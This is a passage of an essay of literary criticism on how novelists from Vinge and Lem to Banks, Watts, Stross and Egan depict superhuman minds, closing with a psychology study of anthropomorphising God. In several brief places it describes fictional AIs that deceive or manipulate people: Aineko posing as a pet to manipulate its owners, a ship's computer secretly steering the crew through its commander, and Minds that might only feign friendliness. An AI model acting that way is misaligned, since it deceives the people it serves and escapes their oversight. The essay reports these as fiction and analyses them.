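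Vinge was partly bluffing about this expertise. In a note to the chapter, he considers inventing a consistent system of classes for Powers and placing Old One in it, but marks the idea with his code for suggestions he saw no need to follow. "Type 73" therefore belongs to a classification he never worked out. He could assert a science of Powers without developing it, as other authors do with starship engines, because readers only need to see that the characters rely on it.

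Powers rarely communicate for more than five or ten years. Old One has done so for eleven, so its name is a joke. Ravna's explanation extends the analogy with animals in Vinge's 1993 paper. She reasons that human-like races run through everything their Zone allows in a few thousand years, and that change in the Transcend is faster still, so it is no surprise that Powers don't last. The inference is weaker than she thinks, because humans change their world much faster than mice do and yet live much longer. The silence makes better sense if a Power turns into something that no longer deals with us, which is another of the explanations people in the Beyond have heard. Even if Powers do die, eleven years would be eleven million years of thought for a mind running a million times faster than ours.

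Another note suggests that Powers only seem fickle "because of our small interface with them". Someone who overheard one sentence in every thousand of an ordinary conversation would find the speakers capricious too. This is a good example of reasoning from bandwidth, since it attributes the apparent fickleness to the limited connection rather than to the Powers' character.

When a Power has to explain itself, Vinge falls back on a human analogy. One Power refuses to help against the Blight, and Vinge summarised its position for Gizmodo as that of a homeowner who would rather put up with a neighbour poisoning the plants than get into a gunfight. The reasoning holds without the homeowner, because any mind might avoid a fight in which it would lose more than it could gain. Vinge also chose his Powers carefully. He told Gizmodo that the Transcend contains beings more like superintelligent plants,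 and that the Blight is "a bottom feeder", one of the few that try to make a living at the boundary with the lesser Zones. Readers therefore meet only the superhuman minds that have some business with people, not the better ones.

### Writing a Power from the inside

Vinge broke his own rule once, in the opening of the novel, *Prolog* (1992), which describes the Blight's birth partly from the Blight's own point of view. A note beside the text reads, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" In the first lines, the narrator asks how to explain or describe what is happening, and adds, "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails."

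For a while, Vinge describes the Blight through system attributes such as speed. As it grows, each hour is longer to it than all the time before, then each minute, then each second. Ten seconds bring more change than ten thousand years of human civilisation. When a ship tries to escape, the Blight breaks into its computers with a laser and has a few milliseconds left in which to act, but a mechanical process has already begun, and the Blight can only watch the ship explode. The scene is convincing because Vinge found a task in which speed of thought makes no difference.

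Vinge then has to describe how the Blight reacts. The narrator says that it felt things "more, and less, than a human might feel", suggests "Try emotions", and goes through elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief. Each emotion is paired with the fact that prompted it, such as elation with the discovery that the Blight will survive, and suspicion with the discovery that somebody has fooled it. A reader could delete the names of the emotions and still know how well the Blight was doing at achieving its aims. At the end the narrator admits that "simple hunger" might be more accurate. In an earlier draft Vinge then asked what emotion a fungus needs, but he cut the line because it clashed with his description of Countermeasure.

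The humans also have to keep a secret from the Blight. They hide a data container on the ship, and although the Blight can hear every word they say, it learns of the container only by finding an entry in their inventory. Vinge explains this by giving the Blight blind spots, which someone cleverer than the humans installed long before. The whole plot relies on the same solution, and no human ever outthinks the Blight. People carry Countermeasure to the place where it can work, and Countermeasure then acts against the Blight by pushing the Slow Zone outwards over a large part of the Beyond. The novel never makes clear how it does this or who built it. The victory is also uncertain, since Vinge said in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011) that nobody knows the fate of the Blight's empire.

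### The Power's agent

Pham Nuwen believes he is a lucky survivor. Relay's owners found his frozen body, and Old One wants to buy him. It gradually becomes clear that Old One may have assembled him for its own use, and that his memories may not be real. When the Blight kills Old One, the dying Power forces part of itself, which the characters call "godshatter", into Pham's mind. From then on he knows things he can't explain and feels driven to actions whose purpose he can't see, until at the end he uses Countermeasure and dies.

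In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* (1993), Vinge said that making Pham "what he is" gave him a direct witness to the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers. Pham was a practical witness for a human author because Vinge could write Pham's conscious thoughts as a man's and present the superhuman part as hunches that turn out to be right. Six years later, he offered Hanson the same idea of a person with extraordinary "intuition" as a serious guess about superhuman minds. The novel shows what having such intuition might be like, and Pham often finds it frightening. But it doesn't make the guess any more likely, since Pham's hunches are right because Vinge decided they would be.

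### A group mind that readers can follow

The children land among the Tines, whom Regehr, in *The Children of the Sky*, describes as "intelligent packs of individually unintelligent dog-like creatures". A pack usually has four to eight members. It has one name, one personality and roughly human intelligence. The members think together by exchanging ultrasound, and a member alone is little more than an animal.

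Nearly everything about Tinish life follows from that fact. When two packs come close, the sound of one disturbs the thoughts of the other, so packs keep their distance and can't easily work side by side. If a member strays too far, the pack becomes stupider. When a member dies, the pack has to take in another and becomes a slightly different person. In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge compares the difficulty of absorbing new members to human problems with sex and family. He wrote in a newsletter piece for Tor/Forge that each member is clearly mortal, but the pack may last far longer, "with mortality a matter of contingency and definition". The ruler Woodcarver has survived for centuries by bringing her own pups into the pack. Her enemy Flenser breaks packs up and recombines their members to make the servants he wants.

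The Tines are aFictional version of Vinge's selves that copy, merge and change size, on a scale small enough for a reader to follow. The physics is also fairly realistic. Sandberg's limit on the width of a human-like mind is the distance light covers in a tenth of a second. Sound in air covers only about 34 metres in that time, and ultrasound fades quickly, so a mind made of dogs and linked by sound should have to stay within a small field. During the novel the Tines acquire radios, and a pack wearing them can spread out over miles and remain one person, as one would expect from the same calculation.

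Vinge left out much of what might make a strongly superhuman being different from a pack. Each member of a pack contributes less than a human mind, but the parts of such a being might be human or better, and might object to being parts. The ghosts in the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, who get about a page, come closer to that case. They are copies of two of the archaeologists, living inside the growing Blight, and they can remain two separate people only by keeping the link between them almost as narrow as speech.

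The Tines were also easier to write. In *The Easier Part* Vinge said that the story of Ravna and her companions was "by far the harder" plot, and in *Behind the Scenes* he recalled that the Tines' plot went smoothly from the start. The troubles he listed with Ravna's story were mostly ordinary writing problems rather than problems with depicting the Powers. Ravna began as a secret agent, which made the background hard to present, and he hadn't learned how to summarise a long voyage. The Tines did give him some trouble with language. He told Locus in 2008 that their nature affects almost every idiom. If a Tine says that he is a little bit hungry, it may mean that one of him is, so the writer has to make clear when a metaphor is only a metaphor.

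### Spiders in translation

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place thousands of years earlier, entirely inside the Slow Zone, so it has no superhuman minds, and its characters can't know that the other Zones exist. The nearest thing to a superhuman mind is Focus, a condition that a group of humans called the Emergents induces with a virus, which makes people obsessed with a single speciality. Teams of the Focused do work that no machine in the Slow Zone can do. In 1993 Vinge had imagined a superhuman mind with single-minded components like these, and in the novel he made the components people so that readers could see what the arrangement does to them.

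In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, two human fleets secretly watch a planet whose star goes dark for 215 years out of every 250. Its inhabitants, whom the humans call Spiders, sleep through the dark in frozen shelters. Much of the book follows a family of Spiders with names like Sherkaner Underhill and Victory Smith, who drive cars, worry about their children and argue with conservative neighbours. This cosy portrayal makes it easy to forget that they are many-legged aliens.

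These chapters turn out to be the work of human translators, who are themselves Focused. *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011) observes that the translators deliberately made the Spiders seem nicer, and that the people who finally land find something much stranger than they had pictured. Vinge had thought about this trick for years. In a note to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he looked for a remark that would excuse how un-alien some of his aliens seemed. A consultant suggested that everybody in the Beyond used translating machines that kept most species from seeing what the others were really like.

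The translators match things by how they relate to other things. A Spider who studies nature and annoys his superiors becomes an eccentric professor, and a Spider's shelter becomes something like a family home. These matches let the reader predict most of what the Spiders do, including whom they will trust and what they will fight over. But the reader is wrong about everything the translators added on their own, such as faces, rooms and tones of voice. The chapters don't mark these additions, so even a careful reader can't identify them until the humans land on the Spiders' planet.

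The Spiders are no smarter than humans, which makes the example stronger. If a translator can hide this much about a mind at our own level, a human-like analogy could hide at least as much about a superhuman one. Vinge never shows the same scenes without the translators, so we don't learn how the Spiders experience their own lives.

### Rabbit

Vinge told Ottinger that the run-up to the Singularity, unlike its consequences, could be known. *Rainbows End* (2006) is set during the run-up, around 2025, when most people wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses. Alfred Vaz, a senior Indian intelligence officer, is secretly developing a way to control minds because he thinks weapons of mass destruction will soon be cheap enough for anyone to buy. His foreign colleagues start looking for whoever is behind it. Vaz needs their search to fail, but they have hired a brilliant and annoying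 stranger who appears only online, as a cartoon rabbit.

Some characters suspect that Rabbit is an artificial intelligence. In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (Farrell, 2006), Vinge was asked whether they were right, and said he didn't think the novel contained a sure answer. He pointed out instead how strange the ordinary people were. Vaz seems impossibly competent, but he has a large staff, and thousands of analysts support the 25 or so marines who guard the south-western United States. Rabbit might be only a more extreme case. This is reasoning from system attributes, because it doesn't matter much whether the resources behind Rabbit belong to a person, a crowd or a program. Vinge borrowed Rabbit's manner from folklore, where rabbits and coyotes are often tricksters.

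Vinge also admitted that, to keep Rabbit in the story, he had to make him worse at hiding than the character should have been. The authorities are hunting Rabbit, so he ought to change his appearance and habits all the time, and a really capable fugitive would remove every resemblance between one disguise and the next. But then neither Vinge nor his readers could have recognised him. "I'm a human writer with normal human abilities," Vinge told Farrell, and so Rabbit nearly always looks like a rabbit. Vinge said he had some theories about what Rabbit was and hoped to write them down in a sequel, but he never published one.

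## How have other writers put superhuman minds on the page?

Vinge made Rabbit easier to recognise than he should have been, because otherwise nobody could have followed the story. The critic Pawel Frelik thinks that anyone who writes about the far side of the Singularity similarly has to convey alienness and still be comprehensible. He made this point in *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review that also covers an anthology of Singularity stories. He was surprised by how few of the stories were really strange. He also pointed out that if Vinge's wall is real, one vision of what lies behind it is as good as another.

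Critics therefore can't judge these stories for accuracy, but they can ask what a story conveys beyond the claim that some mind is much cleverer than ours. Writers have tried very different techniques, and each works up to a point.

### Time, hindsight and research

Yudkowsky has written fiction as well as warnings about AI, including *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling in which Harry thinks like a scientist. He also wrote a guide to creating intelligent characters. katydee (2014) recommended it to readers of the website LessWrong in *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*. According to a comment there, the writer of the web serial *Worm* looked at the guide and replied, "I dunno, I just do what feels natural." Yudkowsky wants readers to see a character thinking, and has little patience with geniuses who merely play chess and use long words. To show the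 thinking of a character cleverer than themselves, authors have to use advantages that the character lacks.

One advantage writers have over their characters is time. Charles Stross mentions in the acknowledgements of *Accelerando* (2005), his novel about a family living through the Singularity, that it took him five years to write, while his characters have to answer each other at once. Yudkowsky once used his readers' time as well. Near the end of his Harry Potter story, Harry's enemies surround him and he has about a minute to save himself. Yudkowsky gave his readers sixty hours to work out how, and threatened them with a shorter and sadder ending if they failed. He had a solution of his own, but in principle asking readers for help is a good way to write a character who is cleverer than the author.

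An author also knows how the plot will turn out. When Sherlock Holmes first meets Dr Watson, he says that Watson has been in Afghanistan, and later explains that he inferred it from a tanned face, a military bearing and an injured arm. A real army doctor who looked like that might have come from Egypt or southern Africa. Arthur Conan Doyle decided on Afghanistan first and then chose the clues, so Holmes couldn't be wrong. A schemer in a novel has the same advantage, because the author decides what the victims will do.

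Authors can also do research, which includes using other people's clever ideas. The makers of the television series *The Queen's Gambit* hired Garry Kasparov to help with the chess, so the heroine plays far better than any of the scriptwriters could.

These advantages all add more human thought, through extra hours, helpers or hindsight, so the result is something a person could have thought of. They are therefore much better suited to portraying weak superhumanity than strong.

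Research is a partial exception, because authors can now borrow from machines. A novelist could give a character one of AlphaZero's games, with moves that no human would have found. But most readers couldn't tell those moves from a strong amateur's. Even a grandmaster might need the program's analysis to see why they were good, so a few pages of real superhuman thought would probably be dull to read.

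### Narrators who become superhuman

In Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), Leon Greco receives an experimental hormone after nearly drowning, and it repairs his brain so well that he keeps getting cleverer. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, describes how Leon leaves the trial, steals more of the hormone and begins to see connections between all fields of knowledge. Leon narrates in the first person and the present tense, so the reader gets his thoughts directly from him.

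At first, Chiang can show how Leon thinks, and readers can follow his reasoning as he outwits the doctors and government agents who are trying to control him. Later, Leon mostly reports that his thinking has improved. He says, "I understand the mechanism of my own thinking," and claims he can watch his mental structures form and interact. He abandons ordinary language for more powerful symbols, but he tells us so in ordinary English, and none of the symbols appear in the story. It is also unclear why he would still be talking to us.

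A second enhanced man, Reynolds, contacts Leon by manipulating the stock market so that the initials of certain companies spell "Greco" when rearranged. This is an example of hindsight, since any author can make an anagram from a name he has already chosen. The two men meet and exchange vast amounts of knowledge in a few gestures, but disagree about what their intelligence is for. Reynolds wants to save the world, while Leon cares only about beauty and the unity of knowledge. People have had both ambitions for thousands of years, and readers couldn't understand the fight without them.

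In Chiang's story, Reynolds defeats Leon by speaking a single word, "Understand." He has spent some time planting associations in Leon's memory, and when Leon understands the word, they combine and destroy his mind. The word doesn't harm readers because its power depends on what was already in Leon's head. This lets Chiang print a superhuman weapon in full without having to invent one. He also ends the story there, so he never has to describe what Leon would have thought next.

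Poul Anderson tried to write superhuman conversation in *Brain Wave* (1954). The earth drifts out of a region of space that has been slowing nerve signals for millions of years, and every person and animal quickly becomes much cleverer. Anderson writes some of the new speech as fragments and explains in brackets what a tone of voice or a gesture adds. The effect is convincing, but couples who have been married for decades already talk like this. Together, the fragments and brackets make an ordinary sentence that took less time to say. That fits his premise, since faster nerves would make people weakly superhuman.

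Anderson also follows Archie Brock, a farmhand with a learning disability who becomes about as clever as the reader after the change. SF Encyclopedia notes that such characters let an author avoid portraying the higher minds directly. After cleverer people lose interest in the farm, Brock keeps it going with the help of some newly intelligent animals. His chapters are easier to believe than those about the cleverer people.

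Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) consists of reports by Charlie Gordon, a man with a learning disability whom surgeons turn into a genius for a few months. His spelling and grammar improve from one report to the next, then get worse. But at his peak, when he is supposedly far cleverer than his doctors, he writes like any educated man. An author can use a character's prose to show his mind rising to the reader's level, but has to tell the reader about any rise beyond that.

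Other authors enlarge a character's senses or stamina instead. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker connected to cyberspace can see in every direction at once. In Dennis Taylor's *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, a dead engineer wakes up as the software controlling a space probe. Matthews recounts that the engineer no longer gets tired or hungry, can copy himself and can switch off strong emotions. He is still enjoyable to read about because none of this has changed how he thinks.

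### A machine that lectures

In most of *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem lets a superhuman machine talk about itself. The book collects introductions to books that don't exist, and its last and longest part presents the lectures of Golem XIV, a computer that the Pentagon built to plan its wars. Golem announces that it has no interest in American military supremacy, and the army eventually lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Irving Creve, the fictional scientist who edits the lectures, writes that the United States spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers". Lem published the first lecture in 1973 and the second in 1981, a year before Vinge began to speak of a singularity. Owczarek's *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* nevertheless treats Golem as an example of one.

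Creve warns that he has had to leave out most of what Golem said, because either nobody alive or only a few specialists could understand it. This is a clever excuse, because readers who complain that Golem sounds like a brilliant and rather rude human essayist can be told they are reading only the part a human could follow. The essayist is largely Lem, who says on Lem.pl that many of Golem's opinions about the accidental creation of man are his own, only "expressed with more emphasis and pathos". He didn't share Golem's view that human emotions are redundant.

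Lem's more original idea was that intelligence doesn't need a personality. Golem can take on any character it likes when it talks to visitors, but it has none of its own and doesn't want one. It says it would have to degrade itself intellectually to become a person. Golem points out that somebody deep in thought forgets himself and is aware only of the problem, and it asks its audience to imagine a more intense form of that state.

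This analogy with humans has a weakness. People forget themselves when they concentrate because they can't attend to much at once. Golem's builders were aiming for over 1,900 times a human's capacity for information, so Golem could presumably keep up a personality with a small part of its mind and think with the rest. Golem would answer that a fixed personality also ties a mind to a narrow range of interests. That happens to people, but evolution gave us our interests along with our intelligence, and a designed mind might combine the two differently.

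Golem tells its audience that they may understand the principles by which it changes from one character to another but can't experience the change themselves. Lem claims less here than Vinge sometimes did, since he allows that humans could learn how such a mind is organised. He imagines a long series of levels of understanding, separated by barriers that a mind can cross in only one direction. Golem offers to show its listeners an "upward abyss of Intelligences, of which you are the bottom", and places itself only a little higher. It compares itself to Gulliver, an ordinary man who seemed a giant only among the Lilliputians. Honest Annie, a more powerful machine, stopped answering questions after nine months of education, and Golem has gone silent too by the end of the book. Golem thinks that Annie crossed one of the barriers without realising that there was no way back.

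Silence is easy to write but ambiguous. Honest Annie might be thinking thoughts that can't be put into words, or she might have broken down. Officials at first suspected her builders of sabotage. Lem gives us only Golem's opinion, and Golem admits that it hasn't made the crossing.

### Sentences that take 135 years to say

Lem put a more exact version of the idea into another part of the same book, an advertisement for an encyclopedia that predicts the future. In its sample pages, languages develop by shrinking long phrases into single words, as "drive-in" replaces a description of a business that serves people in their cars. They also describe a series of languages higher than our own, called metalangs, in which whole treatises shrink to a line. In the second metalang, an encyclopedia article of several pages becomes "The best in n-dighunk begins to creep into n-t-synclusdoche."

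Golem mostly uses the third. Saying one of its sentences in human language would take about 135 years. According to the sample pages, the obstacle is only practical, since every sentence in a higher language has an equivalent in ours. Lem was joking about the idea that humans could in principle understand anything, years before Egan and Sullivan claimed it.

The sentence has about eight words, so each would have to stand for about 17 years of talk. No word can carry that much information by itself. "Drive-in" is short because both speaker and listener already know what a drive-in is. Golem's words could likewise be short only for a listener who already had the concepts, and teaching those concepts would take most of the 135 years. Reynolds's fatal word works the same way.

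Vroedel, a fictional mathematician in Lem's book, sees that somebody has to understand a long definition before shortening it, and that nobody can understand one that takes longer than a lifetime to hear. But this is a problem only if one person has to understand the whole definition before anyone can shorten any of it. Mathematicians shorten their definitions in stages, and each generation starts with the short names that the last one invented. A community that kept doing this for a few centuries might learn to understand Golem's sentence, unless the parts of the sentence made sense only together.

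### Numbered levels

Lem called the study of these levels of mind "toposophy". Volunteers still use the word in Orion's Arm, a science fiction setting they have been building online since 2000. Anders Sandberg, who calculated the limits of planet-sized brains, was one of its founders. The setting extends more than ten thousand years into the future and ranks minds by their "toposophic level". Unenhanced humans are at level zero, and godlike beings, some of whom use whole star systems as brains, are at levels five and six. To reach the next level, a mind has to go through a transformation that many don't survive.

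The ranking lets many writers share a world without contradicting each other. A contributor adding a level-three machine can look up roughly what it can build and whom it can outwit. The ranking also distinguishes superhuman minds from one another, which novelists with a single godlike computer tend to forget to do. A level-five mind might see a level-two mind as hardly more advanced than a human.

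Orion's Arm ranks its minds by level, but it mostly describes each level's hardware and technology. A higher mind has a bigger brain and can make wormholes or materials that lower ones can't. A reader couldn't tell from an unlabelled speech whether the speaker was at level two or level five. A chess rating summarises past results and can be used to predict the next game. The levels in Orion's Arm aren't based on any such results, so they indicate how impressive a mind is meant to be without giving readers a new reason to be impressed.

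### Minds that make jokes

Iain M. Banks wrote superhuman minds that readers would like to have as friends. In his novels about the Culture, a rich and easygoing civilisation spread across the galaxy, machines called Minds run the spaceships and enormous artificial worlds. They choose their own names, such as *So Much For Subtlety*, and gossip, sulk, show off and look after the humans who live inside them.

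In *Excession* (1996), Banks prints the messages that the Minds send each other while they plot about a mysterious object from outside their universe. The messages are funny, and a reader can easily tell the senders apart, but they read like emails between clever human bureaucrats. Banks explains that the Minds do much of their real thinking elsewhere. They spend their spare time in what they call Infinite Fun Space, where they invent and explore universes with different laws of physics. Minds find this much more absorbing than the real universe, which they still have to monitor because they could be switched off there.

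Banks gives his Minds a public side that readers can enjoy, and says that we can't understand their private one. Golem also puts on a personality for visitors, but Lem tells us that there is no person behind it, while Banks's Minds seem sincerely fond of people. This fondness makes the novels attractive, but readers have to take it on trust, because a Mind that only pretended to like us could make the same jokes.

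Banks came closest to portraying a superhuman mind's inner life in *Look to Windward* (2000). A Mind that once fought in a war tells a visitor, "We are close to gods, and on the far side." It says that Minds live faster than humans and have far more senses and much more detailed memories. When it destroyed several inhabited worlds in the war, it made itself witness the deaths of the people who had refused to leave. The scene is moving because we understand guilt, and because the Mind's speed and senses gave it time to take in each death. Banks writes the Mind as a person who cannot forget what it saw, and every difference it mentions is one of degree, as in Vinge's weak superhumanity.

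In *Excession*, even the Minds can't identify the object, and some of them panic or scheme, as people would. This lets Banks write about a mind of unfamiliar intelligence facing something incomprehensible, because its confusion resembles a person's. He says almost nothing about the object itself.

### People who explain what they can't do

Chiang returned to the subject with a piece that fills a single page of the journal *Nature*. In "Catching crumbs from the table", Chiang (2000) wrote an editorial for a scientific journal of the future, in which nobody has submitted any original research for 25 years. Enhanced people, called metahumans, make all the discoveries. They pass them to each other directly from brain to brain, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the best human scientists. (According to Black Gate, Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" when he put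 it in a book two years later.)

Human scientists now study the metahumans' work. Some try to decipher the translations, and experiments have recently confirmed one reading of some ten-year-old papers on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn what principles they work on. A third group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance. Its members use a metahuman device to detect neutrinos from another such machine they don't understand, under the Gobi Desert. They don't understand the detector either, and they have been arguing about the neutrinos.

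Chiang never describes a metahuman or one of their ideas. He conveys the gap through the editor's tone, which is cheerful and a little defensive. The editor assures his readers that humans may notice applications that metahumans have overlooked, and that the inventors of the technology that made metahumans possible "were no smarter than we". His pleasure in what is left shows how much he has lost. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, read the story as postcolonial fiction, and the editor himself mentions that critics have likened his colleagues to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europeans. He replies that the metahumans aren't competing with humans or threatening to absorb them.

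4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), written by a theoretical physicist, calls this picture of science "oddly familiar", and mathematicians with hundreds of machine-made proofs to read might now agree. But Chiang doesn't separate two possible reasons for the humans' difficulty: the metahumans are cleverer, and they publish in a form that human brains can't receive. A human who could use the direct link might find that some of the discoveries weren't so hard. Goldfish are less intelligent than people, but a physicist who can read only poor translations of other physicists' papers may be just as intelligent as they are.

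Peter Watts made an interpreter, Siri Keeton, the narrator of his novel *Blindsight* (2006). Keeton accompanies a crew of heavily modified specialists to an alien object at the edge of the solar system. Surgeons removed half of his brain when he was a child, and he has learned to read people by closely observing their behaviour. His job is to turn the findings of experts and machines into reports that ordinary people can use. He says he doesn't need to understand the findings to do this, and compares himself to the man in Searle's Chinese room.

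This is a good way to make the reader uneasy, since everything in the book comes through somebody who may not know what he is talking about. It is less convincing as a description of a job, because a person who shortens a report has to decide what matters, and he can't do that reliably without some idea of what the report means. Watts seems to know this, since Keeton misjudges both himself and his colleagues, and one of them eventually attacks him to shock him out of his detachment.

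The aliens in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* are far better than humans at solving problems, but they may not be conscious. The ship's linguist has a long, fluent conversation with them in English, becomes suspicious, and insults them to see how they respond. She concludes that they have learned which words follow which, without understanding any of the words. When Watts published the book, no computer could hold such a conversation. Her test would be less conclusive now that people argue about whether chatbots understand what they say.

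Watts also gives the aliens one superhuman feat that readers can fully understand once it is explained. Our eyes jump several times a second, and the brain hardly registers what they see during a jump. An alien detects the electrical activity in the humans' nerves and moves only while their eyes are jumping, so nobody notices it. This feat, like the milliseconds in which Vinge's Blight fails to stop an explosion, comes from asking what a mind could do if it were fast enough.

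Near the end of Peter Watts's *Blindsight*, Keeton learns that the ship's computer had been giving its orders through the commander, because humans don't like taking orders from machines. The computer is the most intelligent member of the expedition, and it has been taking part in the story all along without the reader noticing. Watts only has to make the commander's earlier decisions look different in hindsight, without writing any brilliant thoughts for the computer.

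### Results without reasons

Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, recalls a talk at which somebody might well have wondered what the world would be like shortly after the Singularity. Vinge suggested you might look out to the west and say, "I don't remember a mountain range out there." He didn't say who would have put it there or why. The joke conveys the scale of the change and the observer's helplessness without requiring Vinge to know anything about the minds responsible.

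In much of *Accelerando*, Stross shows superhuman minds only through the results that humans see. The book follows three generations of the Macx family as software minds take the inner planets apart and turn them into computers around the sun. These minds have replaced money with Economics 2.0, which is so complicated that no human can take part in it without brain alterations that would leave little of the human behind. The planets disappear, and refugees collect in the outer solar system, where they try to work out how long they have before somebody wants the material they are living on.

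Stross's Economics 2.0 is a better idea than a godlike computer that talks, because many readers know what it is like to be poor in a system they can't control. But people already take part in an economy they don't understand. Most people with a mortgage couldn't explain how banks create money, and a dog can live comfortably on its owner's income without knowing about it. Stross's humans are in trouble because they have nothing the new minds want to buy and nobody to look after them, and both problems would be just as serious if the system were simple.

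Reviewers agree that the book gets harder to follow as it goes on, but not on whether this matters. Uzwyshyn thinks the difficulty is deliberate, because each part is stranger than the last and the reader comes to share the characters' bewilderment. Fourmilab (2011) observes that even the enhanced members of the family perceive the greatest changes "only dimly from a distance". Frelik named "Nightfall", which later became part of the novel, as one of the few stories he had read that conveyed how estranging the Singularity would be. The method is risky because a lost reader can't tell whether the author has a clear idea of what is happening.

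Stross makes fun of the difficulty in a scene that Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* describes. A journalist asks some of a starship's crew, who are drinking in a copy of a 300-year-old Amsterdam pub, whether they believe in the Singularity. They are all software running on a computer the size of a drinks can, yet they can't agree whether it has happened. Moravec expected people to find the change perfectly clear if their own minds were growing along with the machines. Stross suggests that they might not notice it, just as most of us don't notice how strange our lives would look to our great-grandparents.

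The family also has a robot cat called Aineko, which upgrades itself until it is cleverer than all of them. Stross has since explained that Aineko poses as a pet because it has worked out that people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with one. This gives readers a reason to wonder whether Banks's spaceships are friendly for the same reason.

Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who had taken part in the 1998 debate with Vinge, thought that the most honest response to the Singularity might be awe. The title of his *Terrible Angels* (Broderick, 2012) comes from the poet Rainer Maria Rilke, who wrote that every angel is terrible. Rilke's angels are so much greater than people that their embrace would kill a person. Broderick argued that if change keeps accelerating as Vinge proposed, we can't extend any pattern from the past into the future, and what lies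 ahead is opaque. He belongs to an old tradition of writing about the sublime, in which poets facing a mountain or a god describe how overwhelmed they feel.

Awe suits the strong version of Vinge's claim, because a writer can describe it without knowing anything about its object. For the same reason, it tells readers very little. A person might feel as much awe before a volcano, which has no mind, or before a confidence trickster in a good robe. Liverpool Biennial's *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for new ways of imagining such minds, and tries out gargoyles and dark angels, with people as plants bending towards a strange light. These images are vivid, but no reader could use them to tell one superhuman mind from another. Stross's disappearing planets are more informative, since they at least show that the minds want matter and aren't too particular about whose it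 is. (Broderick was among the people who read early drafts of *Accelerando*, so he wasn't quite an outside judge of it.)

### Writers who don't believe in the gap

Greg Egan doesn't need any of these devices, because he thinks patient people could understand anything. Most of the characters in *Diaspora* (1997) are software minds that live in computers called polises and can think hundreds of times faster than people with bodies. The novel opens with the creation of one of them, Yatima, who has no parents. Egan describes step by step how a program grows a mind from a long string of instructions, until the mind recognises that one of the figures it can see is itself. The chapter is demanding, but the reader never has to accept that something is beyond human understanding.

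Yatima then learns geometry. An older citizen explains how a surface can curve, and that its total curvature stays the same however it is stretched. The theorem is real, so readers who follow the lesson learn it too. Egan can teach it because he knows the mathematics and has taken time over it. He uses the advantages of research and time about as well as anyone can. Frelik mentions Egan's reputation for intellectually challenging prose, and for some readers the difficulty of the physics will suggest a superior mind better than any amount of awe.

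A drawback of Egan's approach is that *Diaspora* can't show whether he is right about universality, since any thought that was really beyond us would be beyond Egan as well. His citizens live for thousands of years, edit their own personalities and travel into universes with extra dimensions, yet they argue and fall in love much as we do, and they discuss ideas as very patient graduate students might. We should expect this if he is right, but we would also see it if he is wrong and has written a very good novel about weakly superhuman minds.

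He does take differences between minds seriously. On Earth, some groups of people with bodies have altered their brains so much that they can no longer understand each other. Others, called bridgers, have changed themselves by small degrees, so that each can talk to those most like them, and together they connect groups with almost nothing in common. Late in the novel, a bridger named Orlando wants to talk to aliens who live in five-dimensional space. He makes a series of copies of himself, each a little more like the aliens than the one before, until the last can speak to them and pass their answers back along the line.

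This is the most practical proposal in any of these stories for communicating with a very different mind. Each copy needs to understand only its neighbours, as an English speaker who knows some French might reach an Italian through a friend who speaks French and Italian. But Orlando hears only what gets through every step. Any alien idea that couldn't be taken apart would be lost along the way, and he might receive a sensible message with no sign that anything was missing.

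## Do stories about superhuman minds teach us anything about real ones?

Egan's Orlando talks to five-dimensional aliens through a chain of altered copies of himself, and he can't tell what gets lost between one copy and the next. In a novel about a superhuman mind, something may similarly get lost between the author's idea, the words on the page, and what the reader imagines. Even if Lem or Vinge had got such a mind exactly right, readers might still have imagined it as a person. Psychologists have some evidence that readers do this, though most of it comes from stories about God.

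### One prayer at a time

Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, asked university students what God is like, and most theologians would accept their answers. Students who didn't believe in God answered as if God existed. Of the 18 students who completed both parts of the first study, 17 agreed that God knows everything, 17 that God can read minds, and 17 that God can do several mental tasks at once. Nobody said that God is in one place at a time.

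The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy traps his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds to decide whether each had been in the story. Of the 66 statements, 44 were about plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. The other 22 added something human that wasn't in the story, such as "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy," so the right answer to each was no.

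The students were right about 86.2 per cent of the plain facts but only 38.8 per cent of the statements about God, which is worse than random guessing. They falsely remembered details that suited a being with one body and one train of thought.

The test has two weaknesses. Because the correct answer to the questions about God was always no, anyone who tended to say yes when unsure would seem to think of God as human. Some of the statements also barely imply that God has limits. In another story, a woman lost in a cave prays aloud and God responds. Students who thought the story had said that God heard her prayer counted as anthropomorphisers (people who give human traits to something that may lack them), though most people who believe in an unlimited God would say that God heard her.

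The third study avoids the first weakness. Barrett and Keil gave 13 other students four of the stories in print and asked them to retell each in their own words. Half of the 52 retellings added something that made God more human, and only two added something that made God less human. In one story, God is listening to two birds beside an airport when a jet lands so loudly that the birds can't hear each other. Several students wrote that God couldn't hear the birds either.

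### A computer that covers the earth

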